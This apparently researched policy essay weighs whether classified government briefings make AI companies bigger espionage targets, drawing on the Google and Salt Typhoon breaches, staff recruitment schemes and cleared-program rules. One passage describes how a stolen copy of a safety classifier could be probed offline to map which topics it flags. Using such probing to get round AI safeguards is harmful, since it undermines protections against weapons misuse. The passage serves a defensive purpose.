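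The Information's *Anthropic Data Fears Prompt Nvidia, Palantir and Booz Allen to Restrict Model Use* reports that large firms have demanded new guarantees, or cut back their use of models, because they fear AI developers could learn from their intellectual property. Cleared staff at an AI company might likewise stop using the internal assistant for anything related to their briefings. If most of the company's work goes through the assistant, they would be much slower at the job that made briefing them worthwhile.

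### Reducing the risk

A company that handles classified material every day needs a separate network for it, and suppliers are starting to offer AI computing in approved facilities. Amazon has launched a cloud for contractors' classified work (Konkel, 2026, *AWS launches Secret Cloud for industry's classified workloads*). *CoreWeave & Leidos are building a classified AI cloud for US spies* (Constantin, 2026) describes a plan to run AI systems inside data centres accredited as SCIFs. These services could save an AI company from building everything itself.

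People also have to want to use the separate network. An anonymous government official told Vincent that twenty minutes with Claude at home produced as much work as four hours on government systems. This is one person's estimate about an unclassified platform, but a gap anywhere near that size would tempt people to use the better tool. A separate network also can't prevent an engineer from remembering a secret after she leaves the room.

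Pre-approved wording deals with that problem more directly. Along with each briefing, the government could provide a few sentences that the engineer may repeat to colleagues or type into the ordinary assistant. In the firmware example, it might approve "treat all firmware signed before March as untrusted, including on spare servers". The government's analysts would need to talk to somebody who knows the company's systems, or they wouldn't think of the spares. Even then, colleagues will ask unexpected questions that the approved sentences don't cover.

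An on-call classification reviewer could answer cleared employees' questions about what is classified. The reviewer needs authority from the government, and employees need a secure line to reach the reviewer because a question may itself contain classified information. If 20 cleared employees each ask two questions a week and each question takes 15 minutes, the reviewer would have ten hours of work a week. But covering every hour of the week takes four or five people, so it would make sense for several AI companies to share a team.

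AI may eventually help with these reviews. Lawrence reports that the Pentagon plans to begin a small trial of an Air Force system for automated classification within six months of an October memo. Wallin thinks automation could reduce mislabelling but worries that it could spread mistakes faster. An AI reviewer could draft an answer on a classified network for a human to approve, which would be useful when servers need an urgent fix overnight.

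For an AI company that receives only occasional briefings, approved wording and a shared reviewer are probably better value than a separate AI network. The company should also make it easy for staff to admit mistakes. A Pentagon checklist reproduced in STIG Viewer's *Security Incident/Spillage* (2026) requires an inquiry or investigation into every incident, but encourages a "common sense approach" once officials have ruled out a compromise. If the engineer in the example had felt safe reporting her message within the hour, security staff might have had to clean up only one conversation and its copies in the logs.

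## Do classified holdings make an AI company a bigger target?

Spillage can leave classified information on an ordinary server, where a thief might find it. A foreign intelligence service may also attack a company specifically to learn what the government has told it. The closest precedent is a break-in at Google.

### Google and the phone companies

In December 2009 Google discovered Chinese hackers in its corporate network. They had tricked an employee into clicking a malicious link and had been looking around for at least a year. Google announced the break-in a month later and said the hackers had stolen source code for its search engine and targeted the email accounts of activists who criticised China's human rights record.

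*Chinese hackers who breached Google gained access to sensitive data* (Nakashima, 2013), in the Washington Post, reported that the hackers had also reached a database with years of information on court orders to monitor people's email, a discovery Google did not mention. The database covered thousands of orders, the most sensitive of which were classified orders from the court that approves surveillance of spies and other foreign targets. A Chinese spymaster who found one of his agents in the database could tell the agent to destroy evidence, leave the country or feed the FBI false information.

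Nakashima's sources were current and former officials who spoke anonymously. They knew the hackers had reached the database but not how much the hackers had learned from it. The idea that the hackers were looking for exposed Chinese agents is an inference, mainly from what the database contained.

David Aucsmith, a senior Microsoft official, seemed to support this inference when he told a conference that hackers had searched Microsoft for accounts under wiretap orders. He called it "brilliant counterintelligence", because a company that receives the orders is presumably easier to break into than the FBI. But Fox Business' *China Hackers Targeted Spy Info in Google Attack* reports that Microsoft denied the campaign had breached its network. Aucsmith also said he had not been citing any specific Microsoft findings about motive.

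The FBI checked whether people under surveillance had switched to other ways of communicating, and found no damage to national security. The hackers may have learned little, or China could have told its agents to change nothing so as not to reveal what it knew.

The hackers who broke into Google also targeted about 20 other companies, and probably few of those held surveillance orders. They would therefore probably have attacked Google even without its database of surveillance orders, but the database made the break-in more valuable to them.

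The second precedent is the hacking of phone companies, which US law requires to build systems for court-ordered wiretaps. In November 2024 the FBI and CISA confirmed that hackers linked to China had broken into several of these companies. The hackers, known as Salt Typhoon, had stolen call records, intercepted the private communications of a small number of people, mostly in government or politics, and copied information that was subject to court-ordered requests. They breached at least nine US firms, according to Nextgov/FCW's *FBI asks public for tips about Salt Typhoon telecom hacks* (2025).

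The theft of court-order data is therefore better established than it was at Google, but the motive is still uncertain. Fortune (2024) reported that the choice of data suggested an interest in foreign-intelligence surveillance, but that officials later thought the hackers wanted wide access to Americans' information. A senior FBI official said their aims were "much broader" than the wiretap systems, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Chinese telecom espionage began with ‘much broader’ aims, officials say* (2024). At two companies, the hackers explored other parts of the network before moving to the wiretap system. This fits a broad search, but hackers with a specific target often have to start elsewhere in the network too.

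In February 2026 the FBI found an intruder in one of its unclassified systems, which held data on whom surveillance targets were contacting. The intruder got in through a third party and exposed the targets' phone numbers, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Suspected Chinese breach of FBI system exposed surveillance targets’ phone numbers* (2026). The Wall Street Journal reported a suspected link to China, which Nextgov/FCW could not confirm. If the link is real, China wants this information wherever it is held, so keeping it away from companies would not be enough to protect it.

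An AI company with a popular chatbot may receive surveillance orders for its users' conversations, as Google did for email, whether or not it wants a cleared program. The nearest equivalent to such an order within a cleared program is a warning about the company's own staff. Suppose the FBI tells a lab's security chief that it suspects an engineer of working for a foreign service, and asks her to leave his access unchanged while it watches him. If the foreign service reads her notes, it learns that it needs to get him out.

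### How secrets could add to the danger

Stolen threat intelligence shows an adversary what the United States knows about it. A stolen briefing and a blocked domain can both expose the source of the intelligence, but the briefing usually contains far more detail.

This information is most valuable to the foreign intelligence service it describes, which may have little use for a frontier model. A small country might lack the chips to run stolen weights but badly want to know whether the FBI has noticed that country's informants. In 2019 the Justice Department charged that Saudi officials had persuaded two Twitter employees to obtain private data on dissidents and critics, and a jury convicted one of the two in 2022. The case shows that such a country may recruit a company's staff for what the company knows about other people.

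Cleared staff are also fairly easy to identify. In 2015 the Office of Personnel Management, which then ran most federal background checks, discovered that hackers had stolen vetting records on 21.5 million people. The records included applicants' questionnaires, which would help an intelligence recruiter find a person's vulnerabilities. US officials suspected China, which denied involvement.

The stolen background-check records are old but still useful against AI companies. Anthropic first advertised for a facility security officer with decades of experience and a clearance. Most such people would have had a government background check before 2015, so a foreign intelligence service may already have a file on them. A younger researcher who gets her first clearance in 2026 is not in the stolen records, though her online profile may mention the clearance.

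In 2025 Max Lesser of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies exposed a network of fake consulting and recruitment firms that advertised to US officials who had recently lost their jobs, and traced it to a Chinese technology company. Reuters could not establish whether the firms worked for the Chinese government or had recruited anyone. Lesser said the network also targeted AI researchers, so a lab's staff could have been targets even without clearances.

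A typical approach starts with something harmless. Eric O'Neill, a former FBI counterintelligence operative, says it may begin at a conference, over drinks or on a dating app (Ma, 2026, *The hottest job in AI right now may be counterintelligence*). A fake consultancy might pay a cleared engineer $2,000 for a report on public AI policy, then $5,000 for one about how her company works with the Pentagon. By the time the consultancy asks for something classified, she has already taken money she should have reported.

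### How much AI companies attract spies already

The main counterargument is that foreign intelligence services already want what AI companies make. In its December statement, the NSA named the labs' models, research and people as targets, but not government secrets. This is weak evidence that the secrets are not the main reason the labs are targeted, since the NSA would have little reason to mention them publicly.

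In September the NSA, the FBI and CISA warned of "aggressive, malicious, and targeted" Chinese distillation of US models (Kelley, 2026, *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn*). Distillation means training one model on another's answers. Anyone who can open enough accounts can try it, so a company faces this threat whether or not it has cleared employees.

Thieves have also targeted research directly. In 2024 the Justice Department charged a Google software engineer with stealing over 500 confidential files on AI while secretly working for companies in China. Fear of theft was reportedly one reason for the pause in cryptography research, which involved the companies' own discoveries.

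The OpenAI bugging case is harder to interpret. On 30 September 2026, staff found an audio recorder, hidden in toilet paper, plugged into the back of a television in an executive conference room. Prosecutors charged an OpenAI engineer, a Saudi citizen. The Justice Department's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026) describes meetings in the room about research, product plans and "government engagements". The device could have captured commercial secrets, and also classified ones if anyone had broken the rules by discussing classified work in an ordinary meeting room.

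ABC News' *Ex-OpenAI worker accused of bugging conference room planned to fly* (2026) reports that prosecutors had not explained what the engineer wanted to do with the recordings. They said he was in frequent contact with a member of the Saudi royal family, who had tried to recruit him to an AI venture, and that a Saudi military official had paid for his family's flights home after his arrest. His lawyers replied that he had booked a family trip for his paternity leave more than two weeks before the alleged bugging and planned to return. The Jerusalem Post's *Saudi ex-OpenAI engineer granted bail in alleged spying case* reports that the judge released him on a $1 million bond in November and said, "There is no spy story that we're talking about right now". The case is good evidence that somebody could bug a leading lab, though so far only weak evidence of foreign espionage.

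The companies' hiring suggests that their concern about spying extends beyond classified work. Ma cites figures from Revelio Labs, a workforce data company, showing that Anthropic had hired 33 people for counterintelligence work by mid-November 2026, up from 14 in 2025 and nine in 2024. OpenAI's number rose from nine in 2025 to 22. In 2026, Anthropic was advertising for only the second member of the industrial security team that runs its cleared program. Counterintelligence staff can protect cleared colleagues too, but a program that small is unlikely to explain so much hiring.

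Much of the security work at AI companies concerns ordinary employees. *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI has put turnstiles and "tented spaces" in its offices, and that Anthropic has hired from US intelligence to watch for threats among its own staff. Anthropic told investors that people regularly apply for jobs under false identities and that foreign states could put pressure on employees after they join. An impostor who gets hired might reach valuable research within weeks. To reach classified information, the impostor would also have to pass a background investigation and be one of the few people with a need-to-know.

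If a leading lab already faces a 95% chance each year that a capable foreign service will try to break in, holding government secrets can raise that chance by at most five percentage points. It can increase the damage from a break-in much more, because the same intruder might steal both the model weights and the classified briefings.

Classified holdings could also affect how hard a foreign intelligence service tries to break in. A service has a limited number of skilled hackers and of software flaws that vendors don't know about, and it may save them for the most valuable targets. The leading labs' models are probably valuable enough to justify using them already. But a 30-person company that tests other developers' models for weapons risks may have little worth stealing except the classified information the government has shared with it, so classified work could turn it from a minor target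 into a major one.

### What the company holds and where

The added danger depends heavily on what the company keeps and who can reach it.

| Holding | What a thief could gain from the company | Defence that comes with it |
|---|---|---|
| Briefing read in a government building | What cleared staff remember | Vetting of staff; the government guards the document |
| Notes in a company safe | Past briefings | Approved safe and records of each document |
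| Classified network on site | Users' questions and the model's answers, perhaps a copy of the model | Secure room, isolation from the internet, government approval |
| Safeguard derived from secrets | Clues about what worries the government | Usually only the company's own security |

If employees read a classified briefing in a government building, the company holds almost nothing about it for hackers to steal, but they may still be able to see how the company reacts. Suppose three cleared engineers visit an FBI office on Monday, and on Wednesday the company orders replacements for every power controller made by one supplier. An intruder who can read calendars and purchase orders would have a good idea what the briefing was about. If the threat is not urgent, the company can wait and disguise the change as routine maintenance.

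A hacker abroad can't reach paper notes in a safe without help from somebody inside, but the risk grows as the notes accumulate. A company that keeps notes from one briefing a month will have 60 sets after five years, which together show what the United States knew about an adversary and when it found out. The Google hackers could have learned so much because the database went back years. With the government's agreement, the company should destroy notes it no longer needs and keep only the instructions it still has to follow.

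A classified network is more attractive to attackers. If military planners repeatedly ask a model about fuel storage at one port, a foreign army that read the questions could learn where the planners expect to fight. That army may want the questions more than the model, so the secrets on a classified network probably do attract a new kind of attacker.

The classified network's isolation makes a direct attack difficult, but the network still has to receive model updates, which engineers build on the company's ordinary systems. This gives a foreign intelligence service that wants to reach the network an extra reason to attack uncleared engineers and their servers, which the secure room does not protect. Moving the network to a government data centre would not remove this risk, because the updates would still come from the company. The company needs to guard its update process about as carefully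 as the network itself.

Safeguards derived from secrets usually reveal less than the secrets themselves, but they sit on ordinary servers. Anthropic's nuclear classifier contains no classified information, but a thief with a copy could privately test 100,000 questions on it and see which combinations of topics it flags. Without a copy, the thief would have to ask those questions through Claude accounts, which Anthropic can monitor and close. NNSA presumably accepted some of this risk when it released its list of indicators. Anthropic could reduce the risk cheaply by protecting the classifier as carefully as Claude's weights.

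### The protection that comes with a clearance

A cleared company must report suspicious contacts and losses of classified information to the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA), which receives such reports from thousands of contractors. A suspicious contact might be a stranger from a conference who keeps asking an engineer about a Pentagon project. One odd email from a recruiter means little, but DCSA may notice that the same recruiter has written to five companies. An uncleared company can report the email to the FBI, but it doesn't have to and probably won't.

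Cleared companies must also cooperate with official investigations into how they protect classified information. Nakashima reports that after the Google break-in, the company refused to let an FBI agent investigate at its headquarters without guarantees about the inquiry's scope, and argued with the government for months over access to technical logs. A clearance would make such a refusal harder, but the company could still argue that logs from its ordinary network had nothing to do with classified information.

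The biggest benefit of a cleared program should be better warnings. A single warning that a foreign service has recruited someone in the data centre could be worth more than the program's entire cost. But former officials told Congress in July that US agencies had not kept pace with China's efforts to steal technology (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Spies are targeting US AI labs, experts warn Congress*). A company therefore can't count on the government to detect a spy before it does.

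Inspections help less than they could because DCSA does fewer than half of those it is supposed to do. A company could also pass every inspection and still have its best model stolen, because the NISPOM has no rules for model weights. An inspector checks the safe, the secure room and the classified computers, but has no general duty to ask who can copy the weights from the company's commercial servers.

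The required insider-threat program has a similar gap, because it focuses on people with clearances. If 200 engineers can copy the weights and ten of them are cleared, the rules leave out 95% of the people the company should worry about most. The company can voluntarily extend the program to everyone, and the measures at OpenAI and Anthropic suggest that they already do so in part.

The government could require defence-style security for frontier models. In Marketplace's *AI labs are becoming espionage targets* (2026), Aya Ibrahim of the AI Now Institute says some labs might not want the governance that traditional defence companies face. The labs have a commercial reason to resist, since strict access rules could slow research and exclude foreign staff.

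The warnings are probably worth the risk for a leading lab that reads occasional briefings in a government building, because this adds little for hackers to steal and foreign recruiters already target its researchers. For a lab that runs a classified network, whether the risk is worthwhile depends more on how well the lab protects the ordinary systems that supply its updates. A small testing company has the most reason to hesitate, because it gains powerful enemies it might not otherwise have had.

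### What would settle the question

The best evidence would be a foreign intelligence service's instructions to its own spies. An order for hackers to find a lab's FBI briefings, for example, would show the motive directly. US intelligence agencies may have some instructions like this, but publishing them would reveal that somebody had obtained them.

Researchers could compare attacks on AI companies before and after they received clearances, but only a few companies have cleared programs, and they tend to be the ones with the best models. If a company releases a better model in the same month it receives a clearance, attackers may become more interested because of the model.

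Attack counts can also mislead, because a cleared company may get better at detecting attacks. Suppose a lab faces 100 serious attempts a year and detects 40. After it starts receiving classified warnings, it detects 60. Its records show a 50% increase in attacks, although the number of attempts has not changed.

Evidence of what intruders look for once inside would be more revealing, but companies don't always have it. Many of the phone systems that Salt Typhoon breached did not keep proper logs. Companies that do have the evidence may prefer to keep it quiet. The public learned about Google's surveillance database from the Washington Post, more than three years after Google disclosed the break-in.

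A lab could run a small test of whether government secrets attract intruders by putting two decoy folders on the same ordinary server, one called "government briefing notes" and the other "next model training plan", with an alarm on each. The folders would contain invented material without classification markings, so that a colleague who found them would not have to report a spill of classified information. If intruders consistently opened the briefing notes first, the lab would have some evidence that government secrets interested them more. It would need several break-ins to learn much, and would probably share the results with the FBI but not the public.
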